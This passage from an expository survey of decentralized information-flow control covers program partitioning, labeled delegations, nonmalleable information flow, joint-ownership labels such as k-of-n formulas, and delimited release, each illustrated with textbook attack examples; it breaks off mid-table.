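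*Untrusted Hosts and Confidentiality* (Zdancewic, Zheng and colleagues, 2001) proposed secure program partitioning for such networks. The programmer writes one labeled program as if it would run on a single machine. Each principal signs a declaration of how far it trusts each host (a computer on the network), and a tool called the splitter divides the program among the hosts. An attacker who takes over a host should endanger only the data of principals who declared that they trust that host.

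Every host h has two labels. Ch is an upper limit on how confidential the data sent to h may be, and Ih records who trusts the data that comes from h. Write C(L) and I(L) for the confidentiality and integrity parts of a label L. The splitter may store a variable with label L on host h only if

C(L) ⊑ Ch and Ih ⊑ I(L).

The first condition means the owners of the data allow h to see it. The second means everyone who relies on the data trusts h not to corrupt it. For a program statement, the first condition applies to the data it reads and the second to the data it writes.

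Zdancewic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a puzzle called oblivious transfer. Alice has two secret values, and Bob may obtain exactly one of them, but he does not want Alice to learn which one he chose. Four hosts might be available:

| Host | Whose secrets it may hold | Who trusts data from it |
|---|---|---|
| A (Alice's machine) | Alice | Alice |
| B (Bob's machine) | Bob | Bob |
| T | Alice and Bob | Alice |
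| S | Alice and Bob | nobody |

The rule allows Alice's values on A or T. It excludes B because Alice does not trust B with her secrets, and S because she does not trust S to keep her values intact.

Suppose that only A and B exist. Alice's machine stores both values, and the program fetches one of them depending on Bob's choice. The fetch itself tells Alice what Bob chose, although no data has moved from Bob to Alice. Zdancewic and colleagues call this a read channel. To prevent it, the splitter also works out a label Loc that covers whatever someone could learn from the fact that the program reads the variable. The first condition then becomes

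C(L) ⊔ Loc ⊑ Ch.

In this case Loc includes Bob's policy but the limit for Alice's machine does not, so the splitter rejects the program and reports the read channel.

If T is available, the splitter can store both values there, where Alice cannot observe the fetch. If S is available instead, the programmer has to change the program to copy both values into temporary variables before it reads Bob's choice. S can hold these copies, and Alice's machine receives the same two requests whatever Bob chose.

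Both solutions still require a third party that Alice and Bob trust with their secrets. Zdancewic and colleagues note that protocols with only two hosts exist but leak small amounts of information, so Jif's rules reject them. Partitioning does reduce how much Alice and Bob must trust the third party. For example, neither has to believe that the third party S produces correct data.

A host under an attacker's control can ignore its part of the program and send false messages, so placement alone is not enough. For example, Bob's machine might send two requests almost at once to try to get both values before Alice's machine records the first request. The hosts therefore check each incoming message against the sender's labels. Before a trusted host passes control to a less trusted one, it also obtains a single-use token for the point where control should return. Bob's machine can use its token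 only once, so the second request fails. The researchers had to protect a handwritten version, made for comparison, against the same attack, and they say the automatically generated code helped them get such details right.

They tested the system on four small programs. One simulates a tax service, with a client's trading records on a stockbroker's machine, the bank account on a bank's machine, and the calculation on a tax preparer's. The split version took 0.58 seconds and the handwritten one 0.27. A hundred oblivious transfers took 0.33 and 0.28 seconds respectively. These results show that the method works with a tolerable slowdown on programs of a few hundred lines at most, but they don't show how it would perform on large ones.

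Each principal must still trust the hardware, operating system and supporting software of the hosts it has named, and everyone must trust the compiler. Each host can split the program and keep its own part, so no central machine is needed for the splitting. The hosts can attach a fingerprint of the program and the trust declarations to their messages to confirm that they all started from the same version. The system protects only confidentiality and integrity, so a host can still refuse to do its work.

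### When hosts fail, or no host will do

Hansen and Probst (2005) point out in *Secure Dynamic Program Repartitioning* that the original method fixes the trust relations and the set of hosts once the splitter has run. Fabric, a later distributed system built on the decentralized label model, lets principals change their delegations while programs run. It also attaches access labels to data to control what a request for the data may reveal, which is the same problem that the splitter's Loc addresses.

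Another way to rely less on any one host is to run the same step on several. Zheng, Chong and colleagues combined this with program partitioning in *Using Replication and Partitioning to Build Secure Distributed Systems*. The benefit depends on how the system uses the copies. Suppose three hosts compute the same result. If the recipient accepts it only when all three answers match, an attacker must corrupt all three hosts to change it, but any one host can block it. A recipient that takes the first answer to arrive gets one unless all three hosts fail, but any one host can corrupt the result by answering first.

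*Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust* (Sheff, van Renesse and Myers, 2014) uses labels to calculate such guarantees and lets each participant have its own view of who might fail. In its example, Alice thinks that only Bob might fail, but in any way, including by lying. The other four participants think that Alice might lie and that at most one of the four might crash. A standard protocol for reaching agreement quickly would need at least nine participants to tolerate all these failures, but the paper's version works with the original five. If Alice is wrong about who might fail, she may get a bad result, but her mistake cannot harm a participant whose own assumptions were right.

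Sheff and colleagues leave confidentiality to future work. Replication doesn't help keep a secret confidential, because each additional host with a readable copy could leak it.

Some computations combine secrets that no single host may see. Viaduct, a compiler that Ren and colleagues build on, translates information-flow policies into cryptographic protocols for these computations. The millionaires' program compares Alice's and Bob's wealth, but neither of their machines may hold both figures. The protocol lets the two machines do the comparison together, without a third host like T. In this example, though, Alice and Bob trust each other to follow the protocol, and both depend on the compiler and the cryptography.

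### When delegation becomes a way to release data

The owners must also trust the acts-for relation, although their readers can extend it without asking them. *Flow-Limited Authorization* (Arden, Liu and Myers, 2015) shows how an insider can exploit this.

In an example from Arden and colleagues, a company called Acme labels its trade secrets {Acme: Emp}, where Emp is a group principal for Acme's employees. A competitor, Rival, persuades an employee named Bob to help it. Bob has no authority to declassify Acme's data, but he can add the relation Rival ≽ Bob. Since Bob ≽ Emp, Rival now acts for Emp too, and the ordinary relabeling rule lets any program move the trade secrets from {Acme: Emp} to {Acme: Rival}. They call this a delegation loophole.

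Bob could also memorize a trade secret and tell Rival in person, which no label can prevent. The loophole is more serious because Acme's own system then discloses data to Rival automatically, including data Bob has never looked at.

In what Arden and colleagues call a poaching attack, Bob copies Acme's client list from {Acme: Emp} to {Acme: Bob}. If Acme later dismisses Bob and Emp withdraws its delegation to him, he loses access to the original but can still read the copy, because its label names him. The copying looks harmless when he does it because the new label admits fewer people.

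Both attacks use relabelings that count as safe under Myers and Liskov's rule and so need no special authority. Arden and colleagues conclude that if partly trusted principals can change the acts-for relation, a relabeling that depends on it is a kind of declassification and needs similar controls.

### When a lookup gives something away

Checking the acts-for relation can leak information. In a distributed system, different hosts store different delegations, so a program may have to query another host to check whether p acts for q. If the program sends the query only when some secret value is true, the query reveals that value to the other host.

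The answer to an access request can also leak information. *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2020) describes a social network where only Bob's friends may see his photos and his friend list. Alice, who is not a friend, asks to see a photo. If the site refuses, she learns that she is not on the list, which Bob wanted to hide from people who aren't his friends. If she could also find out who else may see the photos, she could reconstruct the whole list.

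In Hirsch and colleagues' logic, the site cannot securely prove either that Alice is a friend or that she isn't, so it has no secure basis for a decision. Bob has to loosen his policy, for instance by letting each person find out whether they are on the list while keeping the other names private. No mechanism can satisfy both of his original wishes, but a logic of this kind can expose the conflict before the site leaks anything.

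### Labels for the delegations themselves

Arden and colleagues' solution, the Flow-Limited Authorization Model (FLAM), attaches a label to every delegation. The label records who may learn about the delegation and who vouches for its integrity. Each host stores its own delegations and asks other hosts when it needs more, so hosts don't need to agree on one acts-for relation.

A successful query has the form

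H; c; pc; ℓ ⊢ p ≽ q.

H is the collection of delegations stored across all hosts, and c is the host computing the answer. The query label pc, named after the program-counter label in Jif, limits who may learn that someone asked and records who influenced the decision to ask. The label ℓ limits which delegations the proof may use. For example, it can exclude any delegation that lacks Acme's integrity.

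This prevents both of Bob's attacks. His delegation to Rival has only his own integrity. When Acme's system checks whether Rival may read the trade secrets, it accepts only delegations with Acme's integrity, so it finds no proof. When Bob tries to copy the client list, the query label includes his influence, and Acme's policy requires more integrity than he has.

To keep queries from leaking, a host consults only hosts that it trusts both to know about the query and to vouch for the result. A malicious host can still invent any delegation, but Arden and colleagues prove that it cannot influence an answer beyond the authority it already has. They call this property robust authorization and checked the proof by computer.

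FLAM also extends ownership from data to trust relationships. The principal Acme:Bob represents Bob, but Acme controls its delegations. If Bob lets Rival act for him, Rival does not act for Acme:Bob unless Acme agrees. Acme can therefore write policies about its employees without accepting everyone those employees choose to trust.

Arden and colleagues did not formally connect robust authorization to noninterference. Hirsch and colleagues later proved a noninterference theorem for their own logic, which covers both information flow and principals' influence on one another's beliefs. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) develops a programming language in which programs can add trust relationships as they run. It treats each change in trust as a side effect and restricts it with the pc label, much as Jif restricts assignments inside an "if" statement.

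### Trusting someone with only half of the job

FLAM can already separate the power to read from the power to influence, so a principal can delegate either one without the other. Ren and colleagues call this asymmetric delegation and study how it interacts with declassification and endorsement. If Alice delegates only confidentiality to Bob, he may see everything she can. If she delegates only integrity, she trusts that the information he accepts has not been maliciously modified, but she does not share her secrets with him.

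In practice, agents sometimes trust each other only for integrity or only for confidentiality. In the semi-honest setting that cryptographers often study, participants follow the protocol but try to learn each other's secrets, so they trust each other only for integrity. On a blockchain, participants don't trust each other to follow the rules, but all the information is public, so in effect they trust each other only for confidentiality.

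The millionaires' program shows why this matters for the compiler. Write Alice ∧ Bob for the combined authority of both, and Alice ∨ Bob for the authority they have in common, which either of them can exercise. The result of the comparison has confidentiality Alice ∧ Bob but integrity only Alice ∨ Bob, so by itself it fails the requirement that data be at least as trusted as it is secret. With the line "assume Alice = Bob for integrity", the compiler can reason that, for integrity,

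Alice ∨ Bob = Alice ∨ Alice = Alice = Alice ∧ Alice = Alice ∧ Bob,

so the declassification passes. Without such a line, the programmer would have to write the assumption into every label. Adding a third participant would then mean editing labels throughout the program, even in parts that have nothing to do with the newcomer.

Ren and colleagues define delegation precisely by listing possible attackers. An attacker is a set of principals under hostile control. If Alice delegates to Bob, the list leaves out any attacker that controls Bob but not Alice, because an attacker who controls Bob can already do whatever she entrusted to him. More delegation therefore leaves fewer attackers to consider, and Ren and colleagues prove that at least as many programs then count as secure. An unchanged program may pass the check after someone adds an assumption, but it is no safer if the assumption is false.

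### When someone else influences a release

Even if the hosts behave correctly and the delegations are set up properly, an owner's program may still release the wrong data because another party influenced it. Robust declassification addresses this by requiring that attackers learn nothing extra by tampering with a program.

The original definition of robust declassification assumes a particular attacker, but in a decentralized system each owner fears different people. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) explains that Stephen Chong and Myers adapted the definition in 2006 so that, for every principal p, the principals that p does not trust cannot influence the declassification of p's secrets. The same release might therefore be robust from Bob's point of view but not from Preparer's.

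To enforce this, Chong and Myers convert the writers in a label into readers. Everyone who may have influenced the data counts as someone who might read it, and a program may not declassify data that is too secret for those readers.

The oblivious transfer program already contained a check of this kind. Bob's choice determines which of Alice's values the program releases. Alice has no reason to trust a number that comes from Bob, so she has to endorse his choice before the program releases a value. Her endorsement records that she doesn't mind which value he takes, as long as he takes only one.

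Endorsement can undermine this protection, though, if programs may endorse anything. Cecchetti and colleagues give three examples that earlier systems would have accepted.

The first is a password checker. It receives a guess from an untrusted user, endorses it, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the answer. Because the programmer has labeled the guess as secret, like the password, another piece of code may legally copy the password into the guess. The checker then reports a match, and the attacker logs in without knowing the password.

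In the second example, Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Alice's bid has a label that requires both bidders' agreement before anyone can read it. Bob can't read the bid, but his program can compute with it, so he submits

Bob's bid = Alice's bid + 1.

The auctioneer endorses both bids and then opens them. Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without ever having seen Alice's number.

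The third example comes from earlier work by Wittbold and Johnson. A program generates a random secret bit x and sends it to H, an agent with access to secrets. H sends back a number y. The program combines the last bit of y with x and publishes x ⊕ y, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Someone who does not know x should learn nothing about y from this. But H can take a bit z of some other secret and send y = z ⊕ x. The program then publishes

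x ⊕ (z ⊕ x) = z,

so the other secret becomes public.

In all three cases, the program endorses data that its supplier might not have been able to read. The user did not know the password in the guess, and Bob did not know the number in his bid. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore introduce transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse data only if the people who may have written it could also read it. The endorser does not need to be able to read the data.

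This rule makes the programmer correct the labels in the first two examples. The guess must be readable by the user who submits it, so the secret password can no longer flow into it. Alice's bid must belong to Alice alone, which prevents Bob's program from using it to compute a bid that only Bob owns. In the third example, the compiler rejects the program for implicitly endorsing the secret number from H.

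Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into another with related content, as Bob does with Alice's bid. A compiler can check both kinds of release with the same test, which requires that everyone who can influence a piece of data can also read it. This is equivalent to requiring that data be at least as trusted as it is secret.

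One consequence is that data that an attacker can influence but not read must stay secret and untrusted. Earlier systems allowed a program to endorse such data and then declassify it. In 2017, Cecchetti and colleagues left open how to combine their rules with delegations that change as a program runs. Ren and colleagues' 2025 framework handles delegation and nonmalleable information flow together, but assumes the delegations are fixed.

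### A program that stops at the wrong moment

These rules ignore what an observer can learn when a program stops making progress. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* gives the example of a phone app that shows nearby attractions on a map. The app's server is allowed to learn which region the user is in but not the exact location. Labels can stop the app from sending the exact location, but malicious code in the app could hang if the user is in a particular place, and the server could learn something about the location from the silence. If the system automatically restarts programs that hang, the code could reveal more with each run.

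Most information-flow tools tolerate this kind of leak because the strict alternative is very hard to program with. Some strict systems forbid any publicly visible action after a loop whose condition depends on a secret. That would make the map app impossible. A poor signal could make the phone hang while it is finding the location, which would reveal a little about where the user is. Most users would accept that small leak, but not one that the app's author can control.

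*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* treats the fact that a program has continued as information with its own label. A program leaks nothing through its progress if the visible events so far determine whether another one will follow. Otherwise, the programmer can deliberately release the progress information, subject to the same restrictions as other downgrades. For the map app, this allows the small leak from a poor signal and rules out the malicious hang. A compiler can work out where such releases are needed and will find a permitted way to place them if one exists. The definition covers whether another event occurs, but not how long it takes, so an observer with a clock might still learn something.

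### Which trust remains

| Repair | Trust the owners no longer need in common | Trust that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Program partitioning | One computer that everyone trusts with everything | The compiler, the hosts each owner has named, and sometimes a third party that may see several owners' secrets |
| Cryptography inserted by a compiler | A host that may see all the inputs | The compiler and the cryptography, and in the millionaires' example the other party's willingness to follow the protocol |
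| Labeled delegations | A single acts-for relation that everyone accepts | Each owner's own choice of whom to trust, and honest labels on the queries its hosts make |
| Nonmalleable information flow | The good faith of people who supply inputs to a release | Each owner's judgment about what to release and what to endorse |
| Labels for progress | The good faith of code that could stop on purpose | Each owner's judgment about which stops are harmless, and some protection against timing |

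The owners must also agree on the computation. Zdancewic and colleagues list this agreement among the conditions under which partitioning is most useful, and the hosts in their system reject messages from any other version of the program.

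## How can a label express joint ownership?

Information is jointly owned when more than one principal has a claim to decide on its release. Bob's tax form was a simple case because Bob and Preparer had supplied separate data and each kept a veto over the result. A married couple who file one tax return might instead agree that either of them can send it to a bank, or that both must consent. A club with nine committee members might let any five of them open its records.

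So a release may need the consent of every owner, of any single owner, or of some fixed number of them.

### Vetoes and groups

In the decentralized label model, each owner gets a veto by owning a policy. Suppose Alice and Bob give their return the label

{Alice: Alice, Bob; Bob: Alice, Bob}.

Both owners can read the data because each owner's policy lists both of them as readers. Publishing it requires the authority of both, since a program with one owner's authority can remove only that owner's policy.

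If either Alice or Bob should be able to publish the return, they can use a group principal, AliceBob, that each of them acts for. The return then carries the label {AliceBob: AliceBob}. A program with Alice's authority has LA = {Alice: }, which covers AliceBob's policy because Alice acts for AliceBob, so the program may release the return. The same is true of a program with Bob's authority.

Because a group's membership is in one place, if the couple hire an accountant, one new acts-for relation gives the accountant power over everything the group owns. But a program needs only the group's authority to add that relation, and every member has this authority, so Bob could admit the accountant without asking Alice.

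The label {Bob: Alice, Bob} looks similar but gives Alice less. She can read the return, but only Bob can release it.

Consent from a fixed number of owners takes more principals, and it is easier to work out as a logical formula first.

### Labels written as formulas

*Disjunction Category Labels* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) replaced the lists of owners and readers with Boolean formulas over principals. A label is a pair ⟨S, I⟩, where S covers secrecy and I covers integrity.

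Both formulas are in conjunctive normal form, which means a series of clauses joined by ∧ ("and"), each made up of principals joined by ∨ ("or"). For example, the secrecy formula

(Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ Preparer

requires Preparer's consent and that of at least one of Alice and Bob. Another name for a clause is a category, and this gives the labels their name. The formulas contain no negation, so extra consent can never block a release. The system also removes redundant clauses and sorts the rest, which leaves exactly one way to write each policy. The formula True marks public data, and False marks data that nobody may see.

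Data may flow from secrecy formula S1 to S2 if

S2 ⟹ S1,

which means that any set of principals that satisfies S2 also satisfies S1. Slides by Stefan and colleagues give three examples:

- Data may flow from Alice ∨ Bob to Alice ∧ Dan. Any set that contains both Alice and Dan contains Alice, who was enough before.
- Data may not flow from Alice ∨ Bob to Alice ∨ Bob ∨ Charlie, because Charlie alone would satisfy the new formula.
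- Data may not flow from Alice ∧ Bob to Alice, because this drops the need for Bob's consent.

A result computed from two inputs with secrecy formulas S1 and S2 gets the formula S1 ∧ S2. Integrity works in reverse, so data may flow from I1 to I2 if I1 ⟹ I2, and a result computed from both inputs gets I1 ∨ I2 because either party could have influenced it.

Programs also run with privileges, written as a formula P. This is usually a list of the principals that the program acts for, joined by ∧. With privileges P, a program may move data from S1 to S2 if

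P ∧ S2 ⟹ S1.

WebTax's intermediate results have the secrecy formula Bob ∧ Preparer. Under this rule, WebTax may use the privilege Preparer to relabel them as Bob but not as True, which matches the outcomes in the decentralized label model.

The two systems differ in how they treat readers. The 2011 paper describes S as the principals who may observe the data or whose consent is needed. The library's documentation on Hackage, a public archive of Haskell code, describes S as the combinations of principals that may make the data public. Because the same formula determines who may read the data and who may publish it, it cannot directly express {Bob: Alice, Bob}. With the formula Alice ∨ Bob, Alice could publish the data as well as read it.

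Stefan and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with one owner but several readers needs another mechanism, clearance, which limits how sensitive the data a program reads can be. The data can keep the formula Bob, and Alice's programs can receive a high enough clearance to read it without Bob's privilege. Part of the list of readers is then in the settings of Alice's programs rather than in the label.

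### The joint tax return

Suppose Bob enters the couple's tax data and wants both of them to be able to see the result. He gives the data the secrecy formula Bob ∨ Alice and the integrity formula Bob. The return then reaches them as follows:

1. WebTax combines the data with Preparer's database. The result has the secrecy formula (Bob ∨ Alice) ∧ Preparer.
2. WebTax uses Preparer's privilege to relabel the finished return as Bob ∨ Alice.
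3. A program with Alice's privilege can show her the return or publish it, because Alice ⟹ Bob ∨ Alice. A program with Bob's privilege can do the same.

Stefan and colleagues claim that the decentralized label model can express this policy only "through external means". Their example is the arrangement described above, in which someone creates a principal AliceBob and records its relationship to Alice and Bob in a centralized hierarchy.

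They are right that the label {AliceBob: AliceBob} gives Alice and Bob no power until the system also contains the two acts-for relations. This fits the mismatch between the two systems once authority matters, which Montagu and colleagues proved in one direction and conjectured in the other. They explain informally that disjunction category labels have no owner for each policy, while the older model, without acts-for relations, has no way to join two authorities with "or".

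It is less clear whether the older model needs a centralized hierarchy. Myers and Liskov do not require a central administrator for the hierarchy, but Montagu and colleagues describe the one in Jif as centralized state for the whole system. These descriptions are compatible, since many principals can have permission to edit one shared record. Still, somebody must set up AliceBob before Bob can use it, whereas he can write Bob ∨ Alice without any setup.

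Later work has narrowed the gap. In the framework of Ren, Myers and colleagues, any two principals p and q already have a common authority p ∨ q. Disjunction category labels can also support acts-for relations. If p acts for q, the system adds p ⟹ q to the assumptions it uses in every check.

Formulas also make it easy to delegate limited power. A program may pass on any privilege that its own privilege implies. Since Bob ⟹ Bob ∨ Alice, Bob can give an accounting program the privilege Bob ∨ Alice. That program can release the joint return but none of the data that Bob alone owns, because Bob ∨ Alice does not imply Bob.

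### Consent given in steps

In the tax example, Preparer consents before Alice or Bob publishes anything. Stefan and colleagues show that splitting a release into steps like this never reduces the consent the release needs.

Suppose a program with privileges P1 moves data from S to S′, and a program with privileges P2 later makes the data public. The proof is short:

1. The first step is permitted only if P1 ∧ S′ ⟹ S.
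2. The formula for public data is True, so the second step requires P2 ∧ True ⟹ S′, or simply P2 ⟹ S′.
3. If P1 and P2 both hold, then S′ holds by line 2, and S therefore holds by line 1. So P1 ∧ P2 ⟹ S.

A program with privileges P needs P ⟹ S to release the data in one step. The combined privileges P1 ∧ P2 meet this condition. For a longer chain, applying the same argument backwards from the last step gives P1 ∧ P2 ∧ … ∧ Pn ⟹ S.

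The decentralized label model has the same property if the acts-for relation stays fixed. Suppose the first program has authority A and the second has authority B, so that L1 ⊑ L2 ⊔ LA and L2 ⊑ LB. Joining LA to both sides of the second condition gives L2 ⊔ LA ⊑ LB ⊔ LA. Together with the first condition, this gives L1 ⊑ LA ⊔ LB, which is the condition for a single release with both authorities.

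The result covers who consents but not when they consent. If Preparer removes its clause in March, that consent still counts when Bob publishes the return in June. Preparer can't put the clause back on a copy that Bob already has.

Stefan and colleagues describe a login between two programs that distrust each other. The login client, L, receives the password the user types. The authentication service has the privilege of the user, U, and should hand over that privilege only if the password is correct. The service stores a hash of the correct password, a scrambled version used to check later attempts. The hash's secrecy formula is U ∧ L. If it were just U, the service could test guesses against the hash by itself.

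The service compares the typed password with the stored hash, and the answer also gets the formula U ∧ L. The client should not remove its clause and hand over the answer, because a malicious service could have compared the typed password with its own guess, and the answer would reveal whether the guess was right.

The client and the service therefore each supply a small routine that carries that party's privilege and can only return a value. The client's routine removes L from the answer and passes the answer to the service's routine, which returns U's privilege if the password was correct and an empty set of privileges otherwise. The returned value has the secrecy formula L in both cases, so the service cannot find out whether the password was correct. Limiting the number of failed attempts still requires a small piece of code that both parties trust.

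### Two out of three, and five out of nine

Suppose A, B and C jointly own some data, none of them acts for another, and any two of them may release it. The secrecy formula is

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C).

A alone satisfies the first two clauses but not the third. Any two of them satisfy all three clauses.

The owners can also consent one at a time. A program with A's privilege may relabel the data as B ∨ C, because A ∧ (B ∨ C) implies the original formula. Either B or C alone can then read or publish the data, so whoever consents first leaves the decision to either of the other two.

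The decentralized label model can express the same rule with three extra principals, AB, AC and BC. A and B each act for AB, A and C each act for AC, and B and C each act for BC. (AB therefore means "A or B", and it does not have the combined powers of both.) The label is

{AB: AB; AC: AC; BC: BC}.

A program with A's authority can remove the policies of AB and AC but not BC's. A program with the authority of both A and B can remove all three policies. If the owners list A, B and C as readers in every policy, each of them can read the data, but publishing it still requires the authority of two of them.

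The same method works for any k of n owners. A group of k − 1 owners must not be able to release the data, so at least one clause must contain none of them. That clause has to include all the other owners, because if it left one out, that owner could join the k − 1 and the resulting k owners would still fail. Each clause therefore contains n − k + 1 principals, and there is one clause for every way of choosing them:

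number of clauses = C(n, n − k + 1),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n.

| Owners | Consent needed | Clauses | Principals in each clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | any 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | any 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | all 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | any 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | any 5 | 126 | 5 |
| 9 | all 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 21 | any 11 | 352,716 | 11 |

The extreme cases have short encodings, but the encoding of a majority rule grows quickly with the number of owners. The encoding of the five-of-nine rule is the shortest possible in conjunctive normal form. In the older model, it needs 126 extra principals, and each of the nine owners has to act for 70 of them, which makes 630 acts-for relations.

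A committee would probably do better with one principal that represents the whole quorum, which Ren and colleagues allow. For example, the data could carry the label {Committee: Committee}, with no individual member acting for Committee. A small program with Committee's authority would count the votes and release the data after the fifth. This needs only one policy, but the label check no longer guarantees that five members agreed, so the members have to trust the program that counts the votes.

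The choice of k also sets how many owners can block a release. Releasing the data takes k of the n owners and blocking it takes n − k + 1, so under the five-of-nine rule both numbers are five. Lowering k allows a release even if more owners refuse or disappear, but it also lets an attacker release the data by taking over fewer owners' accounts.

### Who writes the first label?

All these rules apply to data that already has a label. In the decentralized label model, data entering the system takes the label of its input channel. Myers and Liskov call the labeling of channels "a security-critical operation" and say that the labels must reflect reality. The system cannot check that they do. For instance, if several people can read a printer's output, the label of its output channel should identify all of them.

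Stefan and colleagues treat assigning labels as a critical design decision for a system's builders. In their tax example, Bob chooses the formula Bob ∨ Alice. He could have written Bob, which would give Alice no say, or Bob ∧ Alice, which would give her a veto. The rules would enforce any of these formulas equally well, even if half the figures came from Alice.

Sometimes the people with an interest in the data do not choose the label. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* describes a system for reviewing conference papers, in which an administrator assigns reviewers and records their conflicts of interest. Trusted code uses these records to label each reviewer's output channel so that reviewers cannot print reviews of papers they have a conflict with. If the administrator fails to record a conflict, the system lets the reviewer print that paper's reviews.

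The rules also do not settle disputes about a label. Suppose Bob has written Bob ∨ Alice, but Alice thinks the formula should be Bob ∧ Alice. She can make a copy with the stricter label, but the original keeps the looser one and Bob can still publish it. If the label is Bob ∧ Alice and Bob thinks his own consent should be enough, he still needs Alice's privilege. In both cases, the existing label applies until the owners agree or someone outside the system intervenes. A strict label is the safer starting point, because the owners can relax it later but cannot recall data they have published. However, it favors whichever owner wants to keep the data secret.

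An owner's departure can also change the remaining owners' power to release the data. It can lock the data permanently if everyone must agree, but if any owner may release the data alone, the others still can. Under the two-of-three rule, C's departure leaves A and B with a veto each. A five-of-nine committee can lose four members and still release the data if the remaining five all agree, but after a fifth departure nobody can release it.

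It is easier to replace an owner before that owner leaves. Suppose D is to take C's place, so that the new formula is

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ D) ∧ (B ∨ D).

C can make this change alone, because C together with the new formula implies the old one. Once C has gone, A and B must make the change together. A cannot do it alone, because A and D would satisfy the new formula but not the old clause B ∨ C.

Owners may also want to take back a privilege they have delegated. Stefan and colleagues propose that the system record the chain of programs through which each privilege passed. In their example, program A delegates principal a's privilege to program B, and program C delegates principal c's privilege to B. B then passes the weaker privilege a ∨ c to program D. If A revokes its delegation, D can no longer use a ∨ c, even though C has not revoked its own. The system checks for revocations only when a program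 uses a privilege, so data that D has already made public stays public.

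## Can owners release a joint result without releasing its inputs?

Suppose A owns a bit x and B owns a bit y. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program computes z = x ⊕ y, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. A and B agree to publish z.

Someone who sees only z learns nothing about x. If z = 1, for example, then either x = 1 and y = 0 or x = 0 and y = 1, and both cases are equally likely. If B then publishes y, which belongs to B alone, anyone who has seen z can compute x, because x = y ⊕ z.

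Mutual information, I(x; z), measures how many bits of information z gives about x on average, and I(x; z | y) measures the same thing for someone who already knows y. In this example,

I(x; z) = 0 and I(x; z | y) = 1 bit.

The second value follows from the rule I(x, y; z) = I(y; z) + I(x; z | y). Together, x and y determine z, so they give 1 bit of information about it, while y alone gives none. The last term is therefore 1 bit. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses this operation as its standard example of synergistic information, which several inputs provide together but not separately. *Biological Information* (2020) also uses it, and calls such information complementary as well.

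### Which rule did B break?

The input x has the label {A: A}, the input y has {B: B}, and the joint result z gets the join of the two, {A: A; B: B}. A program with A's authority removes A's policy from z, and a program with B's authority removes B's. B then removes its own policy from y. B broke no rule of the decentralized label model, because each owner relaxed only its own policies.

The labels of z and y are now both { }, as is their join, so any program may compute y ⊕ z and publish the answer. The variable x still has the label {A: A}, but a public variable contains the same bit.

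A consented to the release of z, but that consent made sense only while y stayed secret, and the label cannot record that condition. If B had published y first, A could have seen that z would reveal x and refused to release z. B never needed to publish y to learn x, because it already knew y and could compute x as soon as it saw z.

Before agreeing to a joint release, an owner has to consider what each reader already knows and what the other owners may publish later. Cryptographic computation hides the inputs during the calculation but cannot change what the result reveals about them.

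Most joint results also reveal more about each input than x ⊕ y does. If the program published x + y instead, a total of 0 or 2 would reveal both bits. That happens half the time, so the sum gives half a bit of information about x even to someone who knows nothing about y.

### Agreeing on an expression

Under the declassification rule, A's authority is enough to remove A's policy from any value, whatever that value reveals. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers proposed controlling what a program releases by having the programmer mark certain expressions as escape hatches. The program may reveal the values of those expressions but nothing else about the secrets.

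Their definition compares two memories, where a memory is the values of all the program's variables at one moment. If two starting memories agree on every public variable and on the value of every escape hatch, a secure program must produce the same public results from both.

For example, a company may want to publish the average of its employees' secret salaries h1, …, hn. The escape hatch is (h1 + … + hn)/n. A dishonest programmer could copy one employee's salary into all n variables before releasing the average, which would then equal that employee's salary. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack. The program is insecure under their definition because swapping two employees' salaries leaves the true average unchanged but can change the program's output.

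Laundering can also extract a secret gradually. In another of their examples, a shop's program may reveal whether a customer's electronic wallet contains enough money for an item. An attacker sets the price to 4, then 2, then 1, and the program deducts each price from the wallet if it holds enough. With 5 in the wallet, the answers are yes, no and yes, which reveal the exact amount. The definition rejects this program too.

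Delimited release has one list of escape hatches for the whole program. Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld (2011), in *Decentralized Delimited Release*, gave each owner its own list. Each owner has a policy for every security level, and each policy is a relation between memories. If the relation contains a pair of memories, observers at that level must not be able to tell them apart. These are the main relations:

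| Relation | Pairs of memories it contains | What an observer may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Id | Each memory paired only with itself | Everything |
| All | Every pair | Nothing |
| Ind(e) | Pairs that give expression e the same value | The value of e |
| S(x) | Pairs that agree on every variable except possibly x | Every variable except x |

The framework combines several owners' policies by taking the union of their relations, so two memories must look the same to observers if any owner requires it. When an owner agrees to release e, the framework intersects that owner's relation with Ind(e), so the owner no longer requires two memories to look the same if e has different values in them.

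A program is secure if, for any two starting memories related by the combined relaxed policies, the final memories are related by the combined original policies.

Magazinius and colleagues illustrate this with two principals, p and q, and two variables, x and y. At the public level, p wants to hide x, so its policy is S(x). Because y is the only other variable, this is the same as Ind(y). The other principal, q, wants to hide both variables, so its policy is All. Now p agrees to release x, and q agrees to release x + y:

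- p's relaxed policy is Ind(y) ∩ Ind(x) = Id, so p no longer objects to anything.
- q's relaxed policy is All ∩ Ind(x + y) = Ind(x + y).
- The union is Ind(x + y).

The public may therefore learn x + y and nothing more. The owners did not have to name the same expression, because p's offer to release x also covers x + y when p does not protect y.

### Laundering a sum

Their second example adds a public variable, z. Both principals want to hide x and y, so each has the policy S(x, y), which relates memories that agree on z. This time p agrees to release only x + y, while q agrees to release x and y individually. Consider two programs:

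1. z := x + y
2. x := y; z := x + y

The first is secure. The second looks as if it releases the same expression, but by then x contains a copy of y, so z reveals 2y. Magazinius and colleagues show the difference with two starting memories:

| Starting memory | x | y | x + y | z after program 1 | z after program 2 |
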